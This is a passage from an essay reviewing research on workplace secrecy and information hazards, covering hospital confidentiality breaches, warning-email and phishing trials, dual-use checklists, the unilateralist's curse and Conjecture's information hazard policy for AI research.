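Trade secrets are closer to information hazards, because employees have to keep them from outsiders while using them at work. In *Should I Keep a Secret?* (2005), the management researcher David Hannah examined whether formally protecting trade secrets makes employees feel more responsible for them. He drew on survey interviews with 111 employees of two high-tech organisations, and distinguished rules that restrict who can see a secret from rules about how to handle it.

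Employees who were more familiar with the restrictions on access felt less obliged to protect secrets, while those who were more familiar with the handling rules felt more obliged. Perhaps employees take a locked door as a sign of distrust and instructions on handling a document as a sign of trust. Both links depended on how strictly employees thought the organisation enforced the rules. But employees who feel obliged to protect secrets may still reveal them. The study also can't show which came first, since an employer may impose tighter restrictions on staff who already seem uncommitted.

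Robertson, Hannah and Lautsch (2015), in *The secret to protecting trade secrets*, point out that companies lose billions of dollars' worth of secrets every year despite confidentiality agreements and similar rules, and recommend building a "secrecy climate". *Listen Do You Want to Know a Secret*, in strategy+business, explains that employees tend to find confidentiality rules confusing, invasive or heavy-handed, so supervisors should present secrecy as a shared value, like safety or good service. This advice is sensible and agrees with the surveys on office security, but nobody seems to have tested it by training some supervisors and not others.

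In *An Examination of the Factors that Influence Whether Newcomers Protect or Share*, Hannah (2007) used interviews with 111 employees of two high-tech companies to develop a theory of how newcomers treat a former employer's secrets. In this theory, newcomers first decide whether something is a secret. They consider whether it is part of their own knowledge, and whether it is public, general or about something that didn't work. If they decide it is a secret, whether they protect or share it depends on which employer they feel more obliged to and identify with more.

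If the AI researcher joins her friend's laboratory, she may find her new colleagues stuck on a problem and know that one of their ideas will fail, because her old team spent six months on it. She may see this as her own experience rather than her old employer's secret, although sharing it could save a rival half a year. If she feels torn, Hannah's theory predicts that she may look for a way to share it that feels fair to both sides, such as saying only that she "wouldn't start there". The theory leaves room for both judgement and norms, because a new employer could make her choice easier by telling recruits not to bring such knowledge with them. However, the theory is based on what people said in interviews, not on observations of what they told their new colleagues.

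### Talk about patients in hospitals

Hospitals are one of the few places where discretion can be observed directly. In *Elevator talk* (Ubel, Zell and colleagues, 1995), four observers rode the lifts at five hospitals and listened to the staff. They heard inappropriate comments on 36 of 259 trips (13.9%). Of the 39 comments, 18 breached a patient's confidentiality, so this happened on at most 7% of trips. The rest included insults about patients and remarks that cast doubt on the quality of care. Doctors took part in 15 of the comments and nurses in 10.

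Hospital staff who discussed patients in lifts almost certainly knew that the information was private. They may have forgotten that strangers could hear them, or they may have been so used to such talk that it no longer seemed like a breach. Workplace norms could explain why they were used to it, since a conversation needs at least one colleague who joins in or lets it pass. But the observers didn't record how the same people behaved elsewhere, so a few habitual gossips could also explain the result.

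In a larger study, *Confidentiality breaches in clinical practice*, Beltran-Aroca, Girela-Lopez and colleagues (2016) recruited 99 medical students to watch for breaches during their placements in different departments of a Spanish university hospital. The students promised to keep the study confidential so that staff wouldn't change their behaviour. In 33,157 hours they recorded 520 breaches, more than half of which involved consulting or revealing a patient's details improperly, such as telling staff who weren't treating that patient. Many of the breaches involved more than one member of staff. In 124 of the 520, about a quarter, the students saw the same person commit the same kind of breach more than once.

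Breaches were least frequent in internal and emergency medicine, with a median of 0.023 an hour, or about one every 43 hours. They were most frequent in a mixed group of smaller specialties, with 0.083 an hour, or one every 12 hours. This gap is much larger than surveys find between whole universities, as one would expect if norms form within small groups. But the students spent only 858 hours in the smaller specialties, and departments also differ in their layout, their patients and how much of their work a student sees. Beltran-Aroca and colleagues blamed 11% of the breaches on poor facilities or organisation. Teaching discretion wouldn't prevent breaches like these, such as when a nurse has to discuss test results in a corridor because there is no private room.

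### Colleagues who saw the warning signs

The case of Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shows how norms can fail even where nearly everything is labelled. Teixeira posted classified documents in online chat groups, and federal agents arrested him in April 2023. The US Air Force inspector general's report, published that December, found that several people in his unit had noticed him looking at intelligence he didn't need for his job. Some who knew more than the others deliberately didn't report all of it, partly because they feared that security officials would overreact. The inspector general concluded that a full report from any of them would probably have shortened the leak by months.

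These colleagues had security training and had noticed the problem. They seem to have been protecting a teammate from what they saw as an excessive response, which is a misplaced kind of discretion. Formal review before disclosure would not have helped either, because Teixeira never asked permission. An employer could try to make reporting less drastic, for example by letting staff raise a small concern without risking a colleague's career.

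One leak can't show how often such silence does harm. Investigators look for missed warnings after a disaster, and many units probably have someone who reads more than his job requires but never leaks anything. But it is hard to blame ignorance of the rules in this case, so another annual course on handling classified documents would probably have made little difference.

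## Warnings, checklists and review before disclosure

People forget their training, and workplace norms are slow to change. An employer can instead introduce a warning, a checklist of questions or a rule to ask somebody first, close to the moment of decision, so that people rely less on memory and character. In one hospital, an email warning almost entirely stopped staff from going back to patient records they had no right to open. Nobody seems to have tested whether a checklist changes what scientists disclose. The case for asking somebody first is persuasive, but it rests mainly on arithmetic.

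### A warning the same night

Between January and July 2018, a monitoring system at a large academic medical centre caught 444 members of the medical staff opening, without permission, the records of patients they weren't treating. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, JAMA Network Open, 2022) reports a trial in which 219 of them received an email on the night of the access. The email said that they had opened a patient's record without a known work-related purpose, and that this violated the patient's privacy. The other 225 received no email. The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over.

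Four of the warned employees (2%) made another unauthorised access by the end of July, compared with 90 of the others (40%). Counting the first offence, the warned employees averaged 1.02 unauthorised accesses each and the others 2.45. The warning email seems to have stopped about 19 in 20 of those who would have reoffended, while the phishing lessons at UC San Diego Health prevented about one click in eight.

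The trial is worth repeating elsewhere, because it took place in a single hospital and its design is unclear. Jiang and colleagues call it nonrandomised but also write that the choice of whom to warn was random. DecenTrialz's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, a registry entry for the trial, describes it as randomised and names Protenus as lead sponsor. Protenus sells software that monitors access to patient records, and Culbertson is its chief executive and co-founder, according to the company's page on the study. The paper's methods section also contains a sentence about Medicaid costs at nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, probably left over from another paper. These problems don't easily explain a gap between 2% and 40%. Even if the hospital didn't choose at random, the two groups would have had to be extremely different to begin with to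 produce that gap.

A more important limitation is that 313 of the 326 repeat accesses in the unwarned group were to the same patient's record as before. The typical offender may have been following the progress of a relative or colleague, which the hospital's rules forbid without written permission. The trial therefore shows that a warning can stop staff from prying into a particular patient's record, but it provides much less evidence about whether people become more careful with information in general.

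The warning also came after the first breach. All 444 employees would have made about 1,090 unauthorised accesses at the unwarned group's rate, compared with about 450, nearly all of them first offences, at the warned group's rate. That is a large improvement for patients, but revealing a dangerous finding even once may be enough to cause harm. The hospital could also send its warnings only because a computer records every opened file, whereas no computer records what a researcher tells a friend in conversation.

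### Reminders without lessons

The hospital email taught its readers little, since medical staff presumably knew that records are private. A phishing experiment suggests that a warning may not need to teach much. Lain and other researchers ran the experiment in 2021 for *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, randomly assigning 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland to nine groups and sending each person three fake emails over six weeks. In some groups, anyone who entered login details saw a training page at once. In others, the person received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. The warning didn't explain how to recognise phishing.

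These are the results for people who entered their details at least once:

| What followed a failure | People | Clicked on at least two emails | Entered details at least twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 52% | 31% |
| Training page at once | 151 | 46% | 22% |
| Warning email | 136 | 33% | 15% |
| Training page and warning email | 143 | 37% | 14% |
| Training the next day | 146 | 37% | 14% |

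The warning worked at least as well as the training page, and was better at preventing clicks. People who received both did about as well as those who received only the warning, which suggests that the advice on the page wasn't useful. Interviews with 25 employees, 20 of whom had failed at least two of the three tests, help explain why. Most of those who had failed remembered the page, but almost none had read it. The few who had read it said they already knew what it said. Their problem was a lack of attention, and one described clicking "Next, next, next" through a mass of emails.

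Lain and the other researchers conclude that training works by reminding people of the threat from fake emails. This is plausible, but they never tested a reminder by itself. Every warning included a threat and went to the employee's manager. Supervisors also made sure that people completed the next-day training, so a supervisor was involved in all three of the most successful conditions. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from supervision. By contrast, promising people a box of chocolates for reporting a fake email had no detectable effect.

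A reminder to be alert probably wears off. The researchers point out that studies that found no benefit from training left longer gaps between tests. The hospital warning's effect seems to have lasted longer, perhaps because employees who have learned that the hospital checks who opens each record can remember this without staying alert.

Another limit of reminders is that they only help people who know the rule and see that it applies. This may be why a warning didn't stop the Dutch shoppers from revealing their bank details. A reminder on a conference dinner invitation not to discuss unreleased results might stop a researcher from telling a story she knows is confidential, but it would do little if she thought the story was just about a funny glitch.

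### A questionnaire for biologists

A checklist can help researchers notice features of their work that they might not have considered. *Dual-Use Quickscan* (Vennis, Schaap and colleagues, 2021) describes a free web questionnaire from the Netherlands Biosecurity Office for people who work with microorganisms. It has 15 questions, each with an explanation and examples from published research. Eleven are about the organism, such as whether it is a high-risk pathogen and whether the research might make it spread more easily, resist drugs or escape detection. One is about whether others could use the resulting knowledge or technology maliciously. The last three are about whether misuse could harm the environment, the economy or society.

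The researcher answers each question yes, no or unknown. The more yes answers she gives, the more likely the work is to have dual-use potential. If even one answer is yes or unknown, the advice is to talk to the organisation's biorisk adviser. If every answer is no, the result is that dual-use potential is unlikely but not impossible. The result, which she can save as a PDF, doesn't settle whether she should publish. Vennis and colleagues recommend repeating the exercise during a project, for example after an unexpected result and before publication.

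A committee of researchers and safety specialists checked the questions for coverage and clarity, but Vennis and colleagues report no test of whether the questionnaire changed anyone's decisions. The website stores no answers, which is a sensible security measure, but the office therefore can't count how many users found a possible hazard. The nearest evidence is discouraging, because guided questions didn't change students' average risk ratings in the iGEM study. The Quickscan could still be useful without changing ratings if it leads to conversations that wouldn't otherwise have happened. A funder could test this by asking a random half of its applicants to complete the questionnaire, then counting how many in each half consulted an adviser or changed their plans.

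Such a low threshold for referral will produce false alarms. Suppose a harmless project had a 5% chance of a "yes" or "unknown" on each question, independently of the others. About 54% of harmless projects would then go to the adviser (1 − 0.95¹⁵). Real answers tend to be correlated, so the share would probably be lower, but an adviser who sees too many harmless projects may stop looking closely. The question about knowledge, which of the 15 most directly concerns information hazards, can instead miss real ones, because a researcher who can't imagine how anyone would misuse her results will answer no.

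### Ten people with the same secret

Often several people know the same sensitive information, and any of them can release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine HIV vaccine researchers who accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publication is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

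The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for people to release information too often when each member of a group can act alone on their own judgement of the common good. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or reckless. The outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic about releasing the information, and a larger group is more likely to include somebody who is far too optimistic. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

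Suppose ten people know about a dangerous finding, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it safe to release. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that someone releases it is about 40%. The table compares two ways of lowering that figure. One is training that improves each person's judgement. The other is a rule that anyone who thinks the finding is safe must ask a colleague outside the group, whose judgement is just as fallible, and release it only if the colleague agrees.

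| | Chance that a given person releases it | Chance that at least one of ten does |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone decides alone | 5% | 40% |
| Training prevents one mistake in eight | 4.4% | 36% |
| Training prevents half of all mistakes | 2.5% | 22% |
| Colleague repeats the mistake half the time | 2.5% | 22% |
| Colleague repeats the mistake a fifth of the time | 1% | 10% |
| Colleague's errors are fully independent | 0.25% | 2.5% |

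Consulting a colleague helps so much because information is then wrongly released only if both people make the same mistake. If each independently makes it 5% of the time, both make it 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025). Even a colleague who repeats half of the first person's mistakes prevents as many wrongful releases as training that halves those mistakes, which is more than most courses are likely to achieve.

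The benefit depends on people following the rule. If nine of the ten consult an independent colleague and the tenth decides alone, the chance of a release rises from 2.5% to about 7%. A person who hasn't noticed the danger may also see no reason to consult anyone, so a rule that applies to every unreleased result would work better than one that applies only to results that seem dangerous.

The weakest assumption is that the ten people err independently. If all ten had the same training and read the same papers, they might all make the same mistake, and the chance of a release could be close to 5% rather than 40%. Consulting someone with the same background would then help little. Experienced reviewers of dual-use research disagree so much that their errors can't all be the same, but this also means the advice would depend on who gave it.

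In principle, people could limit the problem without speaking to each other. A scientist who wants to publish could reason that her choice matters only if everyone else has decided against it, and treat their silence as a sign that she has missed something. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a case where 15 people each have a 75% chance of judging correctly whether a paper would do more good than harm. If good and harmful papers are equally likely, and publishing a harmful one is as bad as withholding a good one, someone who favours publication should go ahead only about 15% of the time.

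On these assumptions, someone would publish a harmful paper 99% of the time if everyone followed their first impression, about 43% of the time if everyone were this cautious, and less than 2% of the time if they voted and accepted the majority's decision. Individual caution would also suppress about 18% of good papers, while a vote would suppress less than 2%. A rule to ask others is also easier to follow, because few people could work out the right degree of caution on their own.

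### Delay and needless secrecy

Consulting others can block the release of harmless results, and the risk grows with the number of people who have to agree. If ten reviewers must all approve a harmless result and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, at least one will object about 40% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues recognise this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, with the most pessimistic person deciding. Asking for advice can also spread the secret, since a scientist usually has to describe a hazard to get a useful opinion on it.

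Needless secrecy can also do harm. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes a case from 2013, when researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins didn't seem to neutralise. Because there was no known treatment, they withheld its genetic sequence, with the journal's agreement. This also limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received the bacterium, they found that an existing antitoxin did work. The secrecy had probably made it harder to discover that the danger was smaller than it seemed.

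Lewis and colleagues warn that late attempts at secrecy can draw attention to sensitive information and show people with bad intentions which methods experts fear most. In 2011, for example, the virologist Ron Fouchier described at a conference how his team had made a bird flu virus spread between mammals. A US advisory board then recommended against publishing that study and a similar one, which led to a long public dispute.

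*Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) proposes that experts review some plans confidentially before experiments begin. Esvelt's example is a team that built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA it had bought. Early advisers might have suggested building a virus of similar size without such a deadly relative. But scientists often keep their plans to themselves for fear that a rival will publish first, so Esvelt wants reviewers with no conflicts of interest.

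A deeper objection is that people who ignored the majority have sometimes been right. Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of US involvement in Vietnam. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, argues that society already discourages dissent enough and that a general rule of conformity would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful dissenters may be easier to remember than harmful ones. They also suggest that a vote could include the people affected by the decision, who might have supported Ellsberg.

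The objection is a good reason not to require permission for everything. It is weaker for technical details that could help someone build a weapon, because nobody can take them back. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) makes a similar distinction. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. The curse matters most where no later check exists, as with new technologies, poorly regulated fields and small risks of disaster.

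AI companies can build a check into their own procedures. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) suggests that a board could review a planned publication or model release itself, check an existing review or commission one from outside. It also mentions that the AI research organisation Conjecture has published a policy on information hazards. A board that meets once a month would be too slow for a finding like the AI researcher's, because hospitals could remain exposed until the board approved a warning to her friend's laboratory.

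## Judgment about information hazards in AI work

A review board can consider a paper or a model release, but people in AI also disclose information in conversation, in shared documents and at conferences, without prior review. Often nobody has told them what is sensitive. The company Conjecture tried to solve this with a detailed written policy on who could know what. The policy relies much more on rules and lists than on teaching people to judge, which is sensible for secrets that somebody has already identified but less helpful for unexpected findings.

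### What people have to decide

In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues reviewed how people in biology, cybersecurity and nuclear technology handle dangerous information, and drew lessons for AI laboratories. They stress that a laboratory can choose what to disclose, to whom and when. It can release a model's weights (the numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run it), let people use the model without giving them the weights, or reveal only what the model can do. It can share these with everyone, with safety researchers or with a few named people, and it can release them in stages.

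The AI researcher, for example, could tell only the makers of the hospital software about her finding until they have fixed the flaws. People who test models for dangerous abilities face similar choices about their results. A public report that a model is good at hacking warns its users, but criminals can also learn from it which model to try.

Labels are often missing because nobody expected the result, and also because some of the harms are indirect. Wasil and colleagues give the example of publicity, which can draw more companies into a race where each feels pressure to neglect safety. They think the release of GPT-3, an early large language model, helped similar models spread faster, partly through the attention it received. A biologist can at least ask whether a mutation would make a virus more contagious, but it is much harder to say whether one more impressive result would speed up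 a race.

Habit matters too, because AI researchers have traditionally put their papers, code and data online. By 2023, some leaders were questioning this. Wasil and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested the culture of open publication might have to end, and that Anthropic wrote that it rarely published work on AI capabilities, to avoid speeding up progress. Anthropic has also said that it regards no area of research as automatically safe to publish and that it formally reviews difficult cases. Its staff must still decide what to say in informal conversation, which rules about papers don't cover.

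People handling unlabeled information need a way to decide how to label it. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects meant to benefit the long-term future, compiled a guide to information hazards. It estimates that reading the guide and the most important articles takes one to four hours. The first step is to assess the information's potency, meaning how many people it could affect, how badly and for how long. If potency is low, the person can go ahead with sharing it. If potency is high, the person next considers how many others already know the information or soon will. If many do, secrecy achieves little, and preventing misuse makes more sense, for example by fixing vulnerable software. If few do, the person should consider sharing only part of it, sharing it with fewer people, or waiting.

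Nonlinear also warns against assuming that something is widely known just because one knows it or because it is technically available. People could always have put poison in capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, but according to the guide, a series of poisonings began only after the idea received publicity.

### Conjecture's policy

Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) left less to individual judgement. Conjecture, a London AI safety company, worried that its research might reveal ways to make AI more powerful. The policy covered only information that could speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of work), such as code, techniques and theories for training models faster. It also barred employees from revealing that the company was using, or even interested in, such a technique from a published paper, because that would attract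 attention to the technique.

Every project had one of three levels:

| Level | Who could know about it | What it took to make it more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list | Agreement from every member of the project and the coordinator |
| Private | Particular groups, such as another organisation | Agreement from every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Nothing, but there was no reliable way back |

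Each secret or private project had a document listing who knew about it and which facts they could mention more widely. The chief executive, Connor Leahy, served as coordinator, with access to all of these projects and the job of settling doubtful cases. Anyone could ask to start a project as secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal.

This system moved most of the judgement from the conversation to the start of the project, when people had time to think and someone to consult. Afterwards, an employee mainly had to check a list. But a hazard can appear before anyone has created a project for it, or fall outside the policy. The hospital finding might well have fallen outside it, since it has nothing to do with training models faster.

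Conjecture also gave employees example scenarios, similar to those a course on discretion ought to practise. If a researcher from another organisation asked what they were working on, employees could describe their public projects and add that the company had others it didn't discuss. They could say this even if they weren't working on a secret project, so the answer didn't reveal whether they were. If someone over coffee shared an exciting idea related to a secret project, they could listen but not join in, even if they might never meet that person again. Adding someone to the list took time, and the company regarded the delay as an advantage.

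An employee who let something slip was supposed to tell the project lead and the coordinator before going back to the listeners. This is good advice, because a hurried request to keep quiet would show the listeners which remark mattered. Another scenario is less helpful. It let employees freely discuss an experiment that was useful for safety and very unlikely to make AI more powerful, but they had to estimate that likelihood themselves.

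Some of the advice is also hard to combine. Employees were supposed to be open about following a secrecy policy if asked directly, but usually to avoid implying that hazardous information existed. One reader of the policy suggested preparing approved statements for staff to rehearse. That would let them practice holding back under pressure, which is the last of Rest's four steps and one that ethics courses tend to neglect.

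Conjecture's policy was to dismiss anyone who leaked information deliberately, even senior leaders, with immediate effect. It promised leniency for mistakes, particularly in the first few months, and encouraged staff to report them quickly. This should have made people less afraid to own up, but the coordinator, Leahy, decided whether a leak was deliberate, so anyone who reported a mistake still had to hope to be believed.

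Conjecture didn't expect rules to be enough. It preferred not to employ people who had difficulty keeping secrets, but conceded that it couldn't be perfectly selective and that most people predict their own behaviour poorly. It therefore considered ways to make secrecy easier to bear, such as making sure nobody had only secret work, or letting a trusted friend know the project in outline. It also wanted employees to be able to keep secrets without losing standing among colleagues. Changing workplace norms in these ways seems more realistic than hoping to hire only discreet people.

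### Thirty people and one secret

Conjecture justified its lists with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. If each has a 95% chance, it is 21%, and at 90% it is 4%. The arithmetic is right, but the company's conclusion that secrets shared with everyone "will leak out" is too strong for the first case, where they would probably stay secret.

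The same calculation shows why shorter lists help:

| People who know | Each 99% reliable | Each 95% reliable | Each 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% |
| 30 | 74% | 21% | 4% |
| 60 | 55% | 5% | 0.2% |

The last row shows what happens if each of the 30 tells one equally reliable partner. Conjecture advised staff not to make exceptions for romantic partners, because everyone would then have to trust everyone else's partner too.

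If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them keep it is 21%. Training that halved each person's chance of leaking would raise this to 47%, and halving the list to 15 people would raise it to 46%. A manager can shorten a list in an afternoon, but that leaves fewer people to spot mistakes or contribute ideas, and Conjecture itself thought that most ideas were valuable mainly for stimulating other people's thinking.

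The calculation assumes that people leak independently, which is doubtful for colleagues who share the same manager, workload and norms. Suppose a company is equally likely to have a careful culture, in which nobody leaks, or a careless one, in which each person is 90% reliable. Average reliability is still 95%, but the chance that all 30 keep quiet is now (1 + 0.04) / 2 = 52%, up from 21%. Assuming independence therefore probably overstates the risk of any leak. But when leaks happen in this example, about three people leak on average, compared with about two if everyone acts independently.

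A more serious omission is that Conjecture's percentages don't specify a period, although it noted that secrets get harder to keep as the years pass. If 99% is each person's reliability over one year, and both people and years are independent, the chance that 30 people keep a secret for five years is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 22%. The percentages are also only illustrations, and nobody at the company could have known which column of the table applied to it.

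### What became of the policy

Conjecture published the policy in its first months, according to *A retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022). The company hoped other organisations would adopt similar rules so that their staff could talk to one another more freely. Many expressed support, but Conjecture reported that none publicly committed to a similar policy.

Outside critics considered the policy fairly standard, much like the rules at hedge funds or in classified research. They worried more about the coordinator. Because only the chief executive could see everything, other employees might not be able to tell whether the company was making AI more dangerous. Outsiders couldn't judge whether Conjecture's main research plan would work, because the company withheld details of it. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down, and left to join ControlAI, a nonprofit that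 campaigns about the risk of extinction from AI. The closure isn't evidence that the policy failed, because showing that would require a record of leaks and of needless secrecy.

Wasil and colleagues proposed a less centralised approach for AI laboratories. A board of safety and security staff would review risky disclosures, and researchers would fill in a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing. Laboratories would also store unpublished findings in private, time-stamped archives. The time stamps could make researchers more willing to keep a result quiet, because they could later prove that they had found it first. The questionnaire is less promising by itself, judging by the iGEM study.

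None of this would necessarily stop a spy. Conjecture wrote its policy to prevent leaks, particularly accidental ones, and left spies to other security measures. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered an alleged spy, whom the FBI arrested. Better judgement does not protect against someone who wants to leak, and integrity tests are poor at finding such rare people.

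### Whose caution to follow

People who worry about AI disagree about what makes it dangerous, so one researcher's serious hazard may seem trivial or absurd to another. *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models*, a forum post, proposes that anyone who hears about such a hazard should keep it to themselves, even if they think the worry is nonsense. "Exfohazard" is the post's word for information that is safe for one person to know but dangerous if it spreads. Nobody knows whose view is closest to the truth, and the correct view may look unconvincing to nearly everyone. If people pass on whatever seems harmless to them, they will release real hazards along with imaginary ones. Without this rule, researchers would confide only in those who already agree with them.

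Taken literally, the rule would let a stranger forbid all talk of birds by declaring birds a hazard. It therefore exempts anyone who already knew the information or later discovers it independently. With this exemption, telling someone about a hazard doesn't make that person more likely to spread it. In the discussion below the post, one reader used the exemption to set a time limit, so that someone who would have made the discovery a week later anyway has to keep quiet only for that week.

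The rule should be easy to teach, because the listener only has to remember who told him about the hazard, not judge it. In effect, the rule puts a label on information that had none. It is harder to follow honestly, because a hint can steer his research towards the same result, and he may then sincerely believe that he would have got there alone. The rule also doesn't restrain the AI researcher, who made the finding herself and so is free under the rule to tell anyone.

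Others think caution has already gone too far. The sharpest complaints come from people in biosecurity, particularly those linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Experienced people there disagree about what is too dangerous to discuss, and they find it hard to explain their reasons to newcomers without discussing it. Newcomers end up copying them or keeping to a few approved topics, such as protective equipment. Nonlinear mentions a survey in which a few members of the movement said that some groups were more cautious than experts considered necessary, and that this harmed the community.

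Secrecy also makes it harder to persuade outsiders. One critic estimates that stockpiling powered respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost about $40 billion, at $500 each for 80 million people. The respirators would last around five years, so the annual cost would be about $8 billion. Governments will want a detailed account of the threat before they pay that much, and advocates who fear information hazards may feel unable to give one.

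The critics still favor caution. They suggest a manual with clearer guidance on what is hazardous, a hotline that newcomers could text for advice, and a closed forum for sensitive discussions.

Supporters of deference could reply that a manual detailed enough to be useful would also show an attacker what experts fear, and that silence is easier to undo than disclosure, a point Wasil and colleagues make about publication. Critics can reasonably answer that people can correct excessive silence only if someone can discuss it, and that those who gave up on the field may not come back. Organisations can also blame hazards for silence that has other causes. One biosecurity grantmaker admitted that lack of time, relations with donors and public image also kept their organisation from sharing more.

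Both sides of the debate over secrecy have to argue from selective evidence. The standard warning against secrecy is the Streisand effect, in which trying to suppress information draws attention to it. Nonlinear points out that most discussions of the effect repeat the same ten or so examples, and that nobody can count the cases in which suppression worked. It is also impossible to count the useful ideas that newcomers never had because they were afraid to talk.

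The practical proposals mostly fit together. Deference applies to information that other people have confided, and a hotline to information that someone has discovered. The hotline seems more likely to improve judgement because it gives people feedback on their own cases. Its advice might vary between advisers, since experienced reviewers often disagree, and suitable advisers are short of time. But if the advisers securely recorded and compared their answers, they would gradually build up the varied, realistic cases that dual-use courses lack.

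### What carries over from other fields

The biology surveys suggest that scientists overlook hazards partly because misuse rarely comes up in their training. Lack of general awareness is probably less of a problem in AI, where the heads of leading companies talk publicly about catastrophe. Recognising a particular hazard may be harder, because hazards in AI change quickly. The American list of dangerous pathogens and toxins stayed in use for a decade, whereas an AI ability that seems alarming in January might be freely available by the autumn. A course built on last year's cases could therefore teach people to protect information that is already widely known and to miss new hazards.

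One advantage of rapid change is that researchers learn sooner whether they correctly predicted how long a secret would last. Biologists who withhold a result may wait much longer to find out.

Two biologists may disagree about how likely an experiment is to cause an epidemic, but both think an epidemic would be terrible. In AI, people disagree about whether faster progress is harmful at all. Conjecture would have kept a faster training method secret, while another company might have announced it proudly. A trainer can teach staff to apply their employer's view consistently, but this teaches them a rule rather than judgment, and they may have to learn the opposite rule if they change jobs.

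Software flaws are an exception, because the harm is concrete and someone can usually repair the flaw. Computer security already has a norm of not publicising a weakness until a fix is available. A course for AI staff could begin with cases like the hospital finding, which have a reasonably clear right answer (tell the people who can fix the flaw, and nobody else for now), and then move on to cases that divide experts.

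Research-ethics courses teach a duty to report findings fully, which may make AI researchers more reluctant to withhold a result. Companies also have financial reasons to publish or keep quiet. Publishing can attract investors and talented staff, as Wasil and colleagues note, while secrecy can protect a product. If employees suspect that their company calls information hazardous just to keep it from competitors, they may stop taking the word seriously, so a course should be open about when secrecy protects profits rather than the public.

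The security trials apply most directly, because staff at AI companies receive deceptive emails like everyone else, and phishing training would probably bring them the same small benefit. The warning emails that stopped hospital staff from prying look more promising. If a company logs who opens its secret project folders and has a list of who is allowed in, it could send a warning the same night to anyone not on the list. These warnings would protect the files but not secrets shared in conversation.

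The closest evidence on conversations comes from the Dutch experiments with callers and strangers, in which the benefit of advance information soon wore off. AI companies can plan for this better than most employers because they know when their staff are going to conferences. They could hold a short role play a day or two before each one.

### How to test such training

Conjecture planned to review its policy every quarter by asking staff what had gone well or badly, and Nonlinear estimated how long its guide takes to read. Neither measures whether people became more discreet. A company or a training programme for new AI researchers could test this with a randomised trial. The organisers could give half the participants a course, then plant a harmless result that looks dangerous in a practice project, without comment. Some weeks later, a friendly stranger at a social event would ask all the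 participants about their work.

The trial would also have to test for excessive secrecy, so at some point a colleague responsible for fixing the problem should ask about it too. Participants would get full marks for telling the colleague everything and the stranger nothing, and would lose marks for telling neither.

The main obstacle would be recruiting enough people. If 40% of untrained people told the stranger and the course cut this to 25%, a trial would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the course cut the rate only to 35%, the trial would need nearly 1,500 in each group. A trial at a single training programme could therefore detect only a large benefit, and several organisations would have to pool their results to detect a small one.
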